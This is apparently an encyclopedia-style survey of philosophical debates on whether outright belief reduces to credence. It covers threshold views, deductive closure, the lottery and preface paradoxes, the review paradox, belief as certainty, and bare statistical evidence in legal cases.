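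The simplest version sets one threshold for all people and all subjects. The threshold might instead vary by person, so that a cautious person needs a credence of 0.95 to believe something and a rash one needs only 0.8. Or it might depend on context, either the speaker's or the believer's. If it depends on the speaker's context, "believes" works like "tall". A jockey's friends may call him tall and a basketball coach may call him short without disagreeing about his height. Likewise, two speakers could give different answers about whether the visitor believes that somebody in the office owns the Ford, though both know that her credence is 0.9. If the threshold depends on the believer's context, she can lose a belief while her credences stay the same.

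Whichever version is right, the Lockean thesis is trivial as a rule for matching beliefs to credences, as Jackson pointed out, if belief just is credence at or above the thesis's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the visitor's evidence supports a credence of 0.9 but she has only 0.6. Her credence is mistaken, and her lack of belief is not a further mistake. The thesis still has consequences, because which credences are rational determines which beliefs are rational. Foley is therefore more open to criticism than someone who defends only the norm, since a single case in which a person rationally has a high credence and rationally lacks the belief would refute his account of what belief is.

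### Where to draw the line

It seems arbitrary to say that a person starts to believe a claim when her credence in it rises from 0.899 to 0.9, since nothing else about her changes. Robert Stalnaker had already objected in 1984 that one could define belief as probability above some number, but that the point of doing so was unclear.

Foley answered that the ordinary word "belief" is vague, and that a theory of belief should be equally vague. Even a sharp and arbitrary line can be harmless, as with millionaires. Someone with $1,000,000 is hardly better off than someone with $999,999, and a different currency would put the line somewhere else. Yet there are millionaires, and being one is just a matter of having enough money. *Beliefs, degrees of belief, and earthquakes*, a philosopher's blog post, makes a similar comparison. Earthquakes differ in strength, and the scale for measuring them is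 partly conventional, but nobody concludes that an earthquake and its strength are separate things.

These comparisons answer the charge that an arbitrary threshold makes belief unreal, but they don't give belief an explanatory role of its own. A millionaire can buy a house because of how much money she has, and the fact that she has more than a million adds nothing to the explanation. Foley could accept this, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that believing something changes how a person reasons. Later philosophers derived a principled threshold from the relative value of true and false beliefs. Making the threshold vague also doesn't resolve the lottery paradox, because as long as some credence below 1 is clearly enough for belief, a large enough lottery still produces the conflict with closure.

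### Giving up closure

Closure can fail with only two beliefs. In *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, van Eijck and Renne (2014) describe a race between three horses whose chances of winning are in the ratio 3:2:1. A woman who believes whatever has a probability above one half believes that horse 1 or horse 2 will win (5/6) and that horse 1 or horse 3 will win (2/3). Together these imply that horse 1 will win, but she does not believe that, because its probability is exactly one half. Van Eijck and Renne build on work by Wolfgang Lenzen to give a complete set of logical laws for belief with a threshold of one half. The corresponding laws for higher thresholds were unknown when they wrote.

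Beliefs at any threshold include everything that follows from a single belief. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) points out that full closure is therefore equivalent to closure under conjunction. The paper also sets out conditions under which beliefs above a threshold are closed. In the Ford example, the visitor has credences of 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for nobody. With a threshold of 0.6, she believes that the car is Alice's and everything that follows from this, so her beliefs are closed. With a threshold of 0.9, she believes only that Alice or Bob owns it and what follows from this, so her beliefs are again closed. With a threshold of 0.7, they are not closed, because she believes that the car is Alice's or Bob's and that it is not Bob's, but not that it is Alice's.

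Foley and Christensen thought closure was a bad requirement whatever belief turns out to be. Like Kyburg, they thought the risks of error in separate beliefs add up, so closure can require a person to believe a conjunction that she can see is probably false. Foley added that she can't always avoid this by giving up some of the separate beliefs, since each may be well supported and any choice among them would be arbitrary.

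Christensen's *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) drew out further consequences of closure. In his example, a society offers a large prize for any history book in which its experts can find no mistakes. A historian who believes every claim in her own book, and who obeys closure, must believe that the book contains no mistakes. If she also believes that the experts are competent, she must believe that she will win the prize and can start planning how to spend it, even though she knows that careful colleagues have tried for years and failed. It's hard to see reasoning this way as an ideal of rationality.

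Leitgeb showed that beliefs can be closed and still all be probable, if a person believes few enough things to begin with. From 2006, the philosopher Paul Thorn had presented an argument that closure must fail for anyone who believes only what is probable, and Foley published a similar one in 2009. Thorn later withdrew his argument because of Leitgeb's result. So the case against closure depends on examples like the historian's, where withholding belief from most of the claims looks worse than failing to believe their conjunction.

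Mark Kaplan objected that giving up closure would deprive deduction of its force. A lawyer can discredit a witness by showing that his statements contradict one another, but on Foley's view the witness could reply that this often happens to reasonable people. Foley answered that it matters how many statements are needed to produce the contradiction. If three propositions can't all be true, the credences in them cannot add up to more than 2, so a person must give at least one of them a credence of 2/3 or lower. If a hundred propositions can't all be true, she may still give each of them 0.99. The contradiction then shows that at least one is false but not which one, and she may have no good reason to change her mind about any of them. Christensen argued more generally that the probability axioms explain why good deductive arguments persuade. If a listener gives each of two premises a credence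 of 0.98, she must give any conclusion that follows from them at least 0.96 or lower her credence in a premise.

This deals with persuasion, but not fully with the use of beliefs as premises. Foley conceded that someone with inconsistent beliefs should not use all of them as evidence, because anything follows from an inconsistent set. He therefore set a higher standard for evidence than for belief. That seems reasonable, but it means that a person's attitude to her premises involves more than confidence above the threshold for belief. Many of Foley's critics would say that this more demanding attitude is what they call belief.

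James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens worked out in 1999 how much consistency survives. By Kyburg's bound on conjunctions, n beliefs with credences of at least t can be inconsistent only if n × (1 − t) is at least 1. The same bound shows how many beliefs a person can combine before the conjunction may be less likely than not:

| Threshold | Smallest number of beliefs that can be inconsistent | Largest number whose conjunction is sure to have a credence of at least 0.5 |
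| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 |

Hawthorne and Bovens also inferred thresholds from beliefs. If a man believes of each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery that it will lose, but has no such belief about a 50-ticket lottery, his threshold is above 0.98 and no higher than 0.99. So if people's beliefs do follow a threshold, we could estimate it from their opinions about lotteries and books, and it need not look arbitrary to an observer.

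### The review paradox

Foley and Christensen were concerned with what a person believes at one time. In *The Review Paradox* (2013), Leitgeb argued that people who give up closure also get into trouble when they learn something. His argument needs three assumptions:

- If a person has the same credence in two propositions, she believes both or neither.
- She learns by conditionalization.
- If she learns something that she already believed, her outright beliefs do not change.

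Suppose she believes A and believes B, but does not believe "A and B". She then learns A. Her credence in A becomes 1, so her credence in B equals her credence in "A and B". By the third assumption, she still believes B. By the first, she must then also believe "A and B". But she didn't believe that before, and the third assumption rules out this change.

Leitgeb's title refers to book reviews, which his argument adds to the story of the preface. A writer believes each claim in his book but not that the whole book is correct. Reviewers then confirm the claims one by one. If learning something he already believed should not change his beliefs, he can never come to believe that the whole book is correct, even after the reviewers have confirmed every claim.

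Anyone who identifies belief with high credence has to accept the first assumption. She will probably accept the second too, although the argument fails if evidence raises the credence in A only to, say, 0.95, since the credences in B and in "A and B" then usually differ. Her best option is to reject the third, and the example of the reviews supports this. A writer with a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 claims has a credence of 0.37 that the whole book is true. After the reviewers confirm 99 of the claims, his credence in the whole book is 0.99. He has learned a great deal, and it would be strange if he had to ignore it because he already believed each claim.

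Learning something a person already believed can also make her lose another belief, and this is harder to defend. The visitor with a threshold of 0.7 believes that somebody in the office owns the Ford (credence 0.9) and that it is not Bob's (0.7). If a reliable colleague tells her that somebody in the office does own it, her credence that it is not Bob's falls to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and she stops believing it.

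*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) examines five principles about learning, including that people should not give up any beliefs when they discover something they already believed. Threshold theories satisfy only the principle that such a discovery should never reverse a belief, and only if the threshold t is above about 0.62. Someone who believes a proposition has a credence of at most 1 − t in its negation. Learning something to which she gave a credence of at least t can raise this to at most (1 − t)/t, which is less than t when t is above about 0.62. Suppose instead that the threshold is 0.6, and the visitor has a credence of 0.4 that the car is Alice's, 0.4 that it is Bob's and 0.2 that it is nobody's. She believes that it is not Alice's and that it is not Bob's. When she learns that it is not Alice's, her credence that it is Bob's rises to 0.67, so she now believes that it is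 Bob's.

A higher threshold makes these effects much smaller. When a person learns something she already believed, her credence in another belief can fall no lower than 2 − 1/t, where t is the threshold. This minimum is about 0.57 for a threshold of 0.7, 0.889 for 0.9, and 0.9899 for 0.99. With a high threshold, a single discovery of this kind can remove only beliefs that were already close to the threshold, though many in a row can do more. The review paradox is a serious problem for someone who thinks that believing something means treating it as settled, because confirming what is settled should make no difference. Foley did not think this. For him, a person can believe something that she gives a 10% chance of being false, so learning that it is true can make a difference.

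### Raising the threshold with the stakes

Brian Weatherson proposed in 2005 that whether a person's credence is high enough for belief depends on the choices she faces. Roughly, she believes a proposition if taking it for granted would not change her preferences among the options that matter to her. Dorit Ganson similarly proposed in 2008 that a person believes something outright only if she is confident enough to act on it.

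Two visitors might both see the Ford parked outside and have a credence of 0.9 that somebody in the office owns it. The first notices that its lights are on. The second sees a dog shut inside on a hot day. Each can tell the office receptionist, but that will reach the owner only if the owner works in the office. Each can instead go to the trouble of having a message read out to the whole building, which is sure to reach the owner.

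| | Somebody in the office owns it | Nobody in the office does | Expected utility at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lights on: tell the receptionist | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Lights on: tell the whole building | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Dog inside: tell the receptionist | 10 | −90 | 0 |
| Dog inside: tell the whole building | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If either visitor took it for granted that somebody in the office owned the car, she would tell the receptionist. The first visitor already prefers to do this, so she counts as believing it. The second prefers to tell the whole building, so she does not. Compared with playing safe, relying on a proposition gains g if it is true and loses l if it is false, so it is worth relying on when one's credence in it is above l/(l + g). This threshold is 4/6, or about 0.67, for the lights and 98/100 for the dog. It rises with the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, so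 making all the utilities a thousand times larger would not change it.

This removes some of the arbitrariness, because the person's own situation determines the threshold. It also links belief to action, which Kaplan's account did not. But it makes beliefs fragile. The second visitor would regain her belief if somebody let the dog out, even though she had learned nothing about who owns the car. Critics raise the same complaint about knowledge, asking how a sudden inheritance could make someone gain or lose it. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder later argued that rational beliefs should be more stable than this.

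Pragmatic encroachment is the thesis that practical matters, such as how bad it would be to be wrong, can affect whether a person knows something or is justified in believing it, even when her evidence stays the same. Ganson thinks that a threshold that moves with the stakes supports this thesis. Weatherson originally used his account to limit it. He held that practical matters affect whether a person believes something at all, and that the theory of justification need not include them as well.

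He later gave up that restriction. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, ties belief to questions as well as choices. A person who believes something gives the same answers to questions, for the same reasons, whether or not she is asked to suppose that it is true. He denies that the rationality of a belief depends simply on whether it is rational to be in this state, or to rely on the belief in every choice the person actually faces. His example is Coraline, who has read in a reliable book that the battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. She is offered a bet that wins her a dollar if this is right, but if it is wrong she must pay the amount written on a slip inside a sealed envelope. She is convinced that the amount is $10, although she has just seen that it is $1 billion. She takes the date for granted and accepts the bet. Accepting it is irrational, since no history book is that reliable,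 but the fault is in her opinion about the envelope, not in her belief about the battle.

Ganson now rejects the view that belief is just credence above a threshold, even one that varies. One of her reasons is a simplified version of Jane Friedman's argument about suspended judgement. Suppose that belief starts at a credence of 0.9 and disbelief at 0.1, and that someone with no relevant knowledge has a credence of 0.5 in each of four independent claims. She suspends judgement about each claim. But her credence that all four are true is 0.0625 and her credence that at least one is true is 0.9375, so on this view she must disbelieve the conjunction and believe the disjunction. It seems at least as reasonable to suspend judgement about these too. Sturgeon's imprecise credences help when there are only four claims. If her credence in each claim covers the range from 0.1 to 0.9, her credence in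 the conjunction ranges from almost 0 to 0.66, so she can still suspend judgement about it. With 22 claims, however, the whole range falls below 0.1, so she must disbelieve the conjunction.

In another of Ganson's cases, Sherlock knows that exactly one of 10,000 people on a cruise ship committed a murder. They are a plumber called Joe, a chef and 9,998 lawyers, all equally likely suspects at first. Sherlock's credence that the chef is innocent is 0.9999. He then finds bloodstained plumbing tools in a place that is very hard for anyone but a plumber to reach, though much easier for the chef than for any of the lawyers. His credence that Joe did it rises to 0.999, and his credence that the chef is innocent falls to 0.9991. Ganson thinks Sherlock may believe outright that the chef is innocent, and send him home, only after finding the tools, even though Sherlock is then less sure of the chef's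 innocence than he was before.

A defender of the threshold can reply that Sherlock believed the chef was innocent from the start. He had no reason to let the chef go, because he could have said the same of every other passenger, and releasing them all would have released the murderer. This is a sensible account of what Sherlock should do, but it gives up the idea that believing the chef innocent entitled him to act on that belief, which was what made the stakes-sensitive threshold attractive.

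Ganson therefore keeps only part of the threshold view and combines it with an account of belief that goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle wrote that someone who believes the ice is thin will say so, object when others deny it, draw conclusions from it, skate warily, shudder and imagine accidents. For Ganson, believing something requires both enough confidence in it and a disposition to react in these ways.

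## Outright belief as certainty, 1995–2026

A credence threshold of 1 for belief never conflicts with closure, whereas any lower threshold does in a large enough lottery. Some philosophers have therefore held that believing something outright just is having credence 1 in it. Early defenders of this certainty view include Bruno de Finetti and Isaac Levi, according to Dodd (2017). The obvious objection is that people believe a great deal but are certain of almost nothing, and much recent work on the view responds to it.

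### What certainty gains

If a person's credences are probabilities and she believes exactly the propositions to which she gives credence 1, her beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence. The risks of error that Kyburg added up are all 0, so the conjunction of her beliefs has probability 1, however many she has, and so does anything that follows from it. Greco (2015), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, points out that people who identify belief with some lower credence have to work hard to explain why beliefs should be consistent at all.

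If belief requires certainty, the lottery and preface paradoxes disappear, because the ticket holder isn't certain that any given ticket will lose and the writer isn't certain of any claim in his book. Clarke (2013), in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)*, argued that this threshold is not arbitrary either, because credence 1 differs in kind from every lower credence in leaving no doubt.

The certainty view also fits the standard logic of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Its postulates are rules for changing consistent and closed beliefs. A person should believe what she learns and keep her beliefs consistent and closed. If the news is compatible with her beliefs, she should give up nothing and add only what follows from her old beliefs and the news together. The wording of the news should make no difference. Learning two things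 at once should have the same effect as learning them in turn, if the second is compatible with what she believes after learning the first.

Gärdenfors showed in 1986 that conditionalization yields this logic if belief is credence 1. If an agent gave the evidence E a credence above 0, her credence in A given E is 1 exactly when she gave credence 0 to E being true and A false, so she already believed "if E then A". After learning E, she therefore believes just what follows from E and her old beliefs. Learning something she already believed changes none of her credences, so the review paradox doesn't arise. If the evidence contradicts her beliefs, she gave it credence 0 and the ratio formula is undefined, so that case needs a further rule.

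Levi and Gärdenfors disagreed about whether belief or credence comes first, a dispute Levi (1999) took up in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* Gärdenfors derived a person's beliefs from her credences. Levi held that a person's beliefs determine which possibilities are serious enough to receive any credence.

Infinite cases are a problem for both. If a process will pick a real number between 0 and 1 at random, each number has probability 0. For each number, a person then has credence 1 that it won't be picked, although she knows that one of them will be. Greco responds by making credence 1 necessary for belief but not sufficient.

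Dodd argued for the certainty view from the nature of belief. To believe something is to represent it as true, as a map of Europe represents Amsterdam as lying east of Paris. The map doesn't leave open that Amsterdam lies west of Paris. But someone with a credence of 0.9 does leave open that she is wrong, so, Dodd concluded, she doesn't believe it. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, answers that "leave open" has two meanings here. The map's content is incompatible with Amsterdam's lying west of Paris, but the person who drew the map may still be unsure that it is accurate. This reply seems right, since a guess is also incompatible with its negation, and guessing doesn't require certainty.

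### Roorda's objections

Jonathan Roorda raised three objections in 1995, in *Revenge of Wolfman*, whose title recalls Jeffrey's "Dracula Meets Wolfman".

- **Differences in confidence.** People are surer of some of their beliefs than of others. Keefe believes both that London is in England and that Bern is in Switzerland, but is surer about London. If both had credence 1, there would be no room for a difference.
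- **Extreme bets.** Someone with credence 1 in a proposition should risk a million dollars on it to win one dollar, because the bet has an expected gain of exactly $1. With a credence below about 0.999999 she should refuse, and most people would refuse such a bet on almost anything they believe.
- **Permanence.** Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. If people always learned by conditionalizing, nobody could ever give up a belief.

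### Credences that vary with context

Clarke answered these objections by letting credences depend on which possibilities a person takes seriously at the time. The person's credence in a proposition is, roughly, the share of those possibilities in which it is true. If she ignores every possibility in which it is false, her credence is 1 and she believes it.

For example, suppose two visitors see a Ford outside an office. The first sees that its lights are on, and the second sees that a dog is shut inside. If they considered every possibility, each would give probability 0.6 to Alice owning the car, 0.3 to Bob owning it and 0.1 to nobody in the office owning it. The first visitor ignores the possibility that nobody in the office owns the car, but the second takes it into account.

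| | Lights on | Dog inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners she takes seriously | Alice, Bob | Alice, Bob, nobody in the office |
| Credence in Alice | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Credence in Bob | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Credence that somebody in the office owns it | 1 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of telling the receptionist | 10 | 0 |
| Expected utility of telling the whole building | 8 | 8 |

Clarke's theory and a theory with stakes-sensitive thresholds predict the same actions from the visitors, and on both theories only the first visitor believes that somebody in the office owns the car. The stakes-sensitive theory gives both visitors a credence of 0.9 but different thresholds for belief, while Clarke's gives them different credences and the same threshold of 1.

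The figures 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 serve as what Clarke calls global credences, which cover the whole space of possibilities. They determine how local credences, the ones held within a context, change when the context changes. If the first visitor notices the dog, she starts to take "nobody" seriously, and her credence that somebody in the office owns the car falls from 1 to 0.9. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, but hers can fall because she hasn't conditionalized on anything. Within a context, she conditionalizes as usual.

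Extreme bets work in the same way. Clarke can have credence 1 that Strasbourg is in France until somebody offers him a bet in which he risks everything he owns to win a pound. The offer makes him think of ways he could be mistaken, so his credence drops and he refuses. Differences in confidence can show up in the global credences. Once Keefe considers conspiracies and false memories, her credence about Bern falls further than her credence about London.

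On Clarke's theory, a person can believe in some contexts that her lottery ticket will lose. When she thinks about the draw, she takes the possibility of winning seriously and doesn't believe that the ticket will lose. When she plans next year's budget, she may ignore that possibility, and then she does believe it will lose. Her beliefs are consistent and closed within each context, but not when combined across contexts. Likewise, a writer can believe each claim as he writes it and stop believing some of them when he thinks about his own fallibility for the preface. As with Levi's questions, this protects closure by limiting which beliefs it applies to.

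### Why certainty need not be permanent

Greco reached a similar position by asking what belief is for. Many philosophers who think that belief and credence both matter hold that limited creatures need outright belief so that they can ignore most possibilities when they reason. Greco accepted this and held that credence divides up the possibilities that remain. For example, someone may take for granted that the day will bring either rain or sunshine, and then need a credence of 0.4 in rain to decide whether to take an umbrella. Whatever she believes is true in all the remaining possibilities, which together have probability 1, so her beliefs have credence 1.

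He added evidence from what people say. "Very probably, the train is late" and "with at least 99% probability, the train is late" are both weaker than "the train is late". If a plain assertion requires belief, and belief requires credence 1, that would explain why someone may say that her lottery ticket will very probably lose but not simply that it will lose. Critics can dispute this evidence, because people also make plain assertions about matters on which they would not bet their savings.

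In reply to the problem about bets, Greco suggested that people believe things for some purposes and not for others. In an example he took from Jack Marley-Payne, a tennis player called Serena plays as if she believes that a cross-court shot will wrong-foot her opponent, but describes her tactics in a way that conflicts with this. She relies on one body of information when she plays and another when she talks. Greco's own example is the clock on his computer, which shows 9:55. He believes that it is 9:55, but he would not bet his life on this to win a penny. If belief is relative to tasks, he can believe that it is 9:55 when telling someone the time but not when deciding whether to bet his life.

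A second example is about whether certainty is permanent. A friend tells Greco that a party starts at 8. He conditionalizes on this, so his credence in it becomes 1. Later he remembers that it is a surprise party, so being late would be bad, and he checks the invitation. His credence must have fallen below 1 by then, or checking would be pointless. One might object that it was never 1, because he conditionalized only on the fact that his friend said "8". But if enough were at stake, he could also wonder whether he had misheard. Greco concluded that a person who never undoes an update probably can't conditionalize on anything.

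Jeffrey would have accepted that conclusion, since his rule for uncertain evidence doesn't require certainty. Greco objects that someone who updated this way would have to keep track of credences over a vast space of possibilities that never gets smaller. If people must ignore possibilities in order to decide what to do, it is hard to see how they could keep updating credences in all of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks both that belief exists to simplify reasoning and that our credence in what we believe is below 1.

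Greco doesn't discuss differences in confidence directly, but his theory allows a natural explanation of them. A person is surer of one belief than of another if it would take more to make her reopen the question. On this explanation, her confidence in a belief depends on how firmly she holds it, not on her present credence.

Levi had rejected the idea that practical considerations should affect which possibilities a person takes seriously, but Greco defended it by comparing belief with conversation. Three boys explaining a board game agree that a die always lands on one of its six faces. Their uncle then offers each a nickel if it does, but wants their savings and half their future earnings if it balances on an edge. One boy says that it might land on an edge, and they stop taking for granted that it won't, though they have learned nothing about dice. Philosophers of language commonly describe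 this as a change in what the speakers jointly presuppose. Greco saw no reason to describe one person thinking through the bet alone any differently.

One can accept all this as psychology and still hold that ideal reasoners would have no beliefs, because they would never be certain of anything. Greco objected that such reasoners could never have to make room for a new possibility, so they would need credences over every possible theory from the start. Scientists keep thinking of theories that nobody had considered before, and there may be no complete list. Greco claimed only that we can ask how people should form beliefs without settling whether this ideal makes sense, not that he had refuted it.

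### Loose speech

In "Full Belief and Loose Speech" (2019), Sarah Moss keeps credences fixed and looks at how people talk about belief. On her account, strictly believing something requires certainty, but we can loosely say that someone believes it if their credence is close enough to 1 for the purposes at hand. In the same way, we can loosely say "it's three o'clock" at 3:02 unless two minutes matter.

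This view gives simple answers to Roorda. People differ in confidence about what they loosely believe because their credences in it differ and are below 1. They refuse extreme bets because their credences are below 1. Such a bet makes the small gap between their credence and 1 matter, so we can no longer say, even loosely, that they believe the proposition. Conditionalization can lower their credences because they were never 1.

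Loose speech also helps with the lottery and preface paradoxes. When the topic is the lottery itself, the small chance of winning matters, so it's wrong to ignore it. In the preface paradox, the writer can loosely believe each claim but not the whole book, since closure governs only strict belief. Small inaccuracies add up across the claims, just as a 57-minute train journey takes about an hour but ten of them take nine and a half hours, not ten.

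The linguistic evidence is mixed. Moss noted that it sounds like a criticism of Smith to say that he believes both that Jones smokes and that Jones might not. Keefe replied that it sounds fine to say that Jones believes something but isn't certain of it. Moss could compare this to "it's three o'clock, but not exactly". John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued that the ordinary notion of belief is weak, so that people need very little evidence to be entitled to a belief. If they are right, the certainty view could still describe a state that matters to epistemologists, but not what people usually call belief. Clarke's *Strong Belief is Ordinary* (2022) rejected the tests they relied on.

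### Keefe's objections and some replies

Keefe thinks that the certainty view leaves people with almost no beliefs, and that making credences depend on context doesn't fix this. Clarke argued against lower thresholds on the principle that someone who believes a proposition has made up her mind about it. Keefe objects, among other things, that Clarke's own believer hardly seems to have made up her mind, since she gives up the belief as soon as she starts to wonder whether to look for more evidence.

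Keefe also asks which possibilities a person takes seriously. They can't be only the ones the person is consciously considering, because there are very few of those at any moment. If we add the ones the person would consider if somebody raised them, we need to separate those the person already took seriously from those that would change the context, and Keefe finds only a sliding scale between the two. The difference between some doubt and no doubt was meant to be sharp, which would make the threshold of 1 less arbitrary, but on this argument it is as vague as any other threshold.

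A defender of belief as certainty can concede that the line around the possibilities a person takes seriously is vague. Wherever we draw it, the propositions true in all those possibilities are consistent and closed under entailment. A threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee this, however precise we make it. The argument from arbitrariness is therefore weaker than Clarke thought, but the argument from logic still holds.

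The betting reply is harder to defend. Clarke holds that at noon, before anyone offers him a bet, he has credence 1 that Strasbourg is in France. Keefe objects that at noon Clarke is already disposed to think it unfair to stake all his possessions on this for a pound. Greco's version handles the objection better, because he can say that at noon the person believes that Strasbourg is in France for most purposes but not for judging that bet. The drawback is that a person no longer has a single credence in a proposition at a given time.

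Keefe argues that global credences are a better measure of how confident someone is. She imagines Betsy, who is giving no thought to conspiracies but is still less sure about Bern than about London. That difference is part of Betsy's current confidence. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?*, an exchange between Clarke and Staffel (2022), Clarke calls credence a technical concept that generalizes belief, as the concept of an ellipse generalizes that of a circle, and says that it often varies with confidence. He could therefore accept that Betsy's confidence differs while her credence doesn't. But many philosophers became interested in credences because they wanted to measure confidence, and this reply gives up much of that reason for using them.

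Keefe's last group of cases is meant to show that confidence doesn't depend on how many possibilities a person takes seriously. A pessimist and an optimist may have the same unlikely disaster in mind, but only the pessimist dwells on it. Clarke could say that the optimist isn't taking the disaster seriously, since refusing to be bothered by a possibility is one way of ignoring it. The careful author is a better case for Keefe. She has gone through the ways a claim might be false and found good but inconclusive arguments against each. Considering these possibilities has made her more confident. On Clarke's theory, she believes the claim only if she then stops taking them seriously, although she knows she hasn't ruled them out.

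Clarke could reply that a person is entitled to ignore some possibilities because they are so unlikely. But if people could ignore any possibility with a global credence below, say, 0.001, they could ignore every possible winner of a 10,000-ticket lottery and be left with no possibilities. Keefe instead gives up closure and accepts a vague threshold below 1. On her view, a person may combine a few beliefs but should be wary of combining very many.

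## Whether bare statistics can justify belief, 2000–2021

Cases from the philosophy of law suggest that it matters where a person's confidence comes from, which it should not if believing something is just being confident enough of it.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagined a woman who breaks both legs swerving at night to avoid a weaving taxi whose colour she cannot see. Only two companies run taxis in the town, and Red Cab operated six in ten of the taxis on the road that night, so the probability that one of its taxis caused the crash is 0.6. A civil claim need only be more probable than not, yet most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay. Thomson simplified a real 1945 case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, in which the injured driver's evidence against a bus company was that it held the only franchise on that street.

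A higher probability doesn't remove the unease. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at the same enemy, one with 95 pellets and the other with 5. A single pellet kills him, and nobody can tell who fired it. The probability that the first man did is 0.95, but it seems wrong to convict him of murder on that basis.

Later writers usually use a version of the story with buses and add a witness for comparison. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) compare two cases. In one, the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in the area. In the other, a witness who is right about 70% of the time recognizes the bus as one of the company's. Courts generally rely on the witness but not on the market share alone, though there are exceptions. In 1980 a Michigan appeal court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow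 truck with a Hertz logo, partly because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

### Mock jurors

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether ordinary people share the courts' reluctance. His participants read about a bus that had killed a woman's dog, estimated the probability that the Blue Bus Company was responsible, and gave a verdict. According to a Korean paper by Seok and Kim, participants given tyre-track evidence put the probability at about 70% on average, with most answering about 80% and a few 50%. Only about 20% of this group found the company liable, although any probability above 50% should have been enough.

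Some participants deciding whether a company with blue buses was liable for an accident learned only that it ran 80% of the traffic on the road. Others read that an attendant at a nearby weigh station, whose entries were right 80% of the time, had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident. The second group was far more likely to find the company liable. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé 1999) describes the finding as a difference between an 80% chance that the defendant did it and 80% reliable evidence that the defendant did it.

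Wells thought that evidence affects people's verdicts only if their beliefs about what happened would change their beliefs about the evidence. Someone who decides that the bus was not blue should also think the attendant's log is probably wrong, but can still believe that the company runs 80% of the traffic. Niedermeier and colleagues preferred another explanation, that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the defendant didn't do it.

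These experiments show that people's verdicts do not simply follow their probability estimates. They don't show that people are right to judge this way, any more than Tversky and Kahneman's results show that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A verdict is also different from a belief, since a participant who refused to hold the company liable may still have thought that its bus killed the dog.

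### Buchak on belief and blame

In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak argued against the view that belief is high credence with pairs of cases like the following. Suppose you leave a seminar room and return to find your iPhone stolen. Only Jake and Barbara were there. You hardly know them, but you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal iPhones. Your credence that Jake took it should be 10/11, or about 0.91. Buchak thinks you still shouldn't believe outright that he did, because he could fairly protest that your evidence is only about men in general. Now suppose that men and women steal equally often, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says she saw Jake take it. Your credence should be 0.9, slightly lower than before, but Buchak thinks you may now believe outright that he took it.

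No single threshold gives both verdicts, and a threshold that rises with the stakes doesn't help, because the stakes are the same in both cases. The argument doesn't assume closure, unlike the lottery paradox. It also implies that someone can rationally lose a belief by becoming more confident. In Buchak's example, Kelly is on a game show and thinks that a contestant who hates her will choose the winner. She believes she won't win, and her credence is 0.95. She then learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide the winner instead. Her credence rises to 0.99, but she no longer believes that she won't win, only that she almost certainly won't.

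Buchak concluded that belief does not reduce to credence because the two respond to different features of the evidence. Suppose that, instead of hearing from a witness, you notice that Jake looks guilty. His being a man and his looking guilty can each make it highly probable that he took the phone, but his guilt would explain only the look. A probability function represents how strongly two things go together but not, in general, which causes the other.

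Buchak's figures suggest that a credence based on a bare statistic is no easier to overturn than one based on testimony. In one case, the evidence is that the Blue Bus Company has 80% of the buses. In another, a witness who is right 75% of the time names the Green Bus Company. If another witness, also right 75% of the time, then says otherwise, credence that the bus was blue falls from 0.8 to about 0.57 in the first case, and credence that it was green falls from 0.75 to 0.5 in the second. Julia Staffel later used such cases against theories on which rational belief is stable high credence.

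But a person may also have a credence in a claim such as "if Jake had not taken the phone, he would not look guilty". Buchak doubts that a rational person must have such opinions, and says that a theory requiring them would make credences much more complex than people ordinarily suppose. Her argument therefore rules out inferring a belief from a single credence more clearly than it rules out every reduction of belief to credence.

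Buchak also concludes that people need beliefs to hold one another responsible, which would answer the Bayesian challenge. Suppose you have a credence of 0.99 that one person shoplifted a candy bar, and 0.2 that another stole from a hungry orphan. You will be mildly indignant with the first person and not at all with the second. If stealing from the orphan is 20 times as bad, the expected wrong is 0.99 for the candy bar and 0.2 × 20 = 4 for the orphan. Blaming in proportion to expected wrong would make you about four times as indignant with the second person, who is probably innocent. Buchak instead proposes that you blame someone if and only if you believe that she did wrong, and that the blame fit the seriousness of the wrong. When deciding on a bet, by contrast, you take even unlikely outcomes into account.

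### What a bare statistic lacks

Thomson's answer was that evidence must be causally connected to the fact it is used to prove. If a witness says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain her testimony. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that ended in a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of its taxis caused the crash. The company's share of the taxis neither explains the crash nor results from it. Thomson accepted that some statistics do have a causal connection. The racial make-up of a firm's workforce can be evidence that it refused someone a job because of his race, since an intention to discriminate would explain both.

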